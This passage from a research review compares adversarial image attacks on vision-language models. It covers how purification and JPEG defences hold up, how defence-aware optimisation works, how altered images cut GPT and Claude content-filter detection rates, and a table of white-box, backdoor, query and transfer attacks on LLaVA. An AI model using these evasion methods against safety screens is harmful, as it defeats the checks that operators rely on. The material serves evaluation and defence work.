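DiffPure was the strongest defence in both studies, but it prevented the attacker's chosen description much more often than it restored a correct one. After purification, models still described SGHA-Attack images wrongly 44 per cent of the time on average. DiffPure itself may have caused some of these errors, but Wang and colleagues give no error rate for purified clean images, so it is unclear how many.

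The effect of JPEG compression varies widely, so a defence's effect on one attack is a poor guide to its effect on another. Compression lowered SGHA-Attack's success rate by 67 points on BLIP-2 but only 12 on UniDiffuser. IAU-FOA's success rate fell by just 5 points in tests on commercial models, probably in part because it allowed pixel changes of 16/255 and optimised each image over several brightness levels.

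Neither 2026 study describes an attacker who adapts to the defence. Wang and colleagues call their tests "defense-aware", but they apply the defences to images from the ordinary attack. An adaptive attacker would include the expected processing in the objective:

choose δ to maximise the average similarity between T(x + δ) and the target picture, over the likely kinds of processing T

The defended rates in the table are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. Adapting attacks to the defence has made them much more effective elsewhere, both against Malik's random-noise defence and against systems that look for near-identical queries.

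Success rates on commercial models already reflect some of these obstacles. When researchers send an image to GPT or Claude, it goes through whatever resizing, compression and screening the company applies. Subtracting the losses in the table from O-Attack's 77 per cent would therefore count some of them twice. A company that builds a product on GPT or Claude may also process images before sending them to the model, and tests of the underlying model don't include that step.

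JPEG compression cut GDA's success rate on GPT-4o from 16.6 to 8.4 per cent, but this test used the version with one surrogate. Zhang and colleagues did not report tests of any defence against the stronger version, which succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time.

An operator might also use a second model to screen images for prohibited content, but a VLM in that role has the same weakness as the model it protects. When Nie and colleagues used O-Attack on unsafe pictures in four categories, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. A content filter would also probably not block a harmless photograph that the attacker has altered to look like another harmless scene.

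Finally, a company can change its model or image processing without changing the name customers use. Nie and colleagues reached most models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. They warn that companies' updates can alter the results, and that a success rate measured on one version should not be applied to another.

Researchers can partly control for this by rerunning an older attack at the same time as a new one. The IAU-FOA study reran MPCAttack, and both attacks did worse on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5. A difference between the models is therefore a more likely explanation than a problem with one attack. Saving the model's replies also helps, because other researchers can rescore them with a different threshold or judge.

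### What a fair comparison would need

Different groups have tried all four kinds of attack on the LLaVA family, which is about the best case for comparing existing numbers.

| Threat model | What counted as success | Limit on the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Schlarmann) | One exact text | 2/255 | 100% |
| Backdoor (BackdoorVLM) | Description of an image the attacker chose | Pattern blended over the image | 94% |
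| Query-based (ZO-SPSA) | Compliance with harmful requests | None | 73% |
| Transfer-based (O-Attack) | Description similar to the chosen scene | 16/255 | 95.5% |

The success rates in the last column can't be compared directly, because the attacks had different goals and limits and the groups used different versions of LLaVA. They therefore don't show that having the weights adds less than 5 points over having only surrogates, or that an attacker does worse with tens of thousands of queries than with none.

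A fair test would use one open-weight VLM and a fixed set of source and target images. Every attacker would try to make the model describe the target scene, using the same prompt, pixel changes of at most 16/255 and one final image per pair. The 16/255 limit would also apply to the backdoor's trigger. Researchers would run the query-based attack once with access to output probabilities and once with access to text alone. They would publish the full distribution of similarity scores, including scores for clean images, and report how many gradient steps, queries or poisoned training examples each attack used.

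Guan and colleagues tested white-box, query-based and transfer-based attacks on the same open models, but not backdoors. Their attacks aimed to make models comply with harmful requests, a goal for which adversarial images transfer unusually badly between models. Even if they had included backdoors, their ranking of the threat models could therefore differ from one based on attacks that aim to produce false descriptions.
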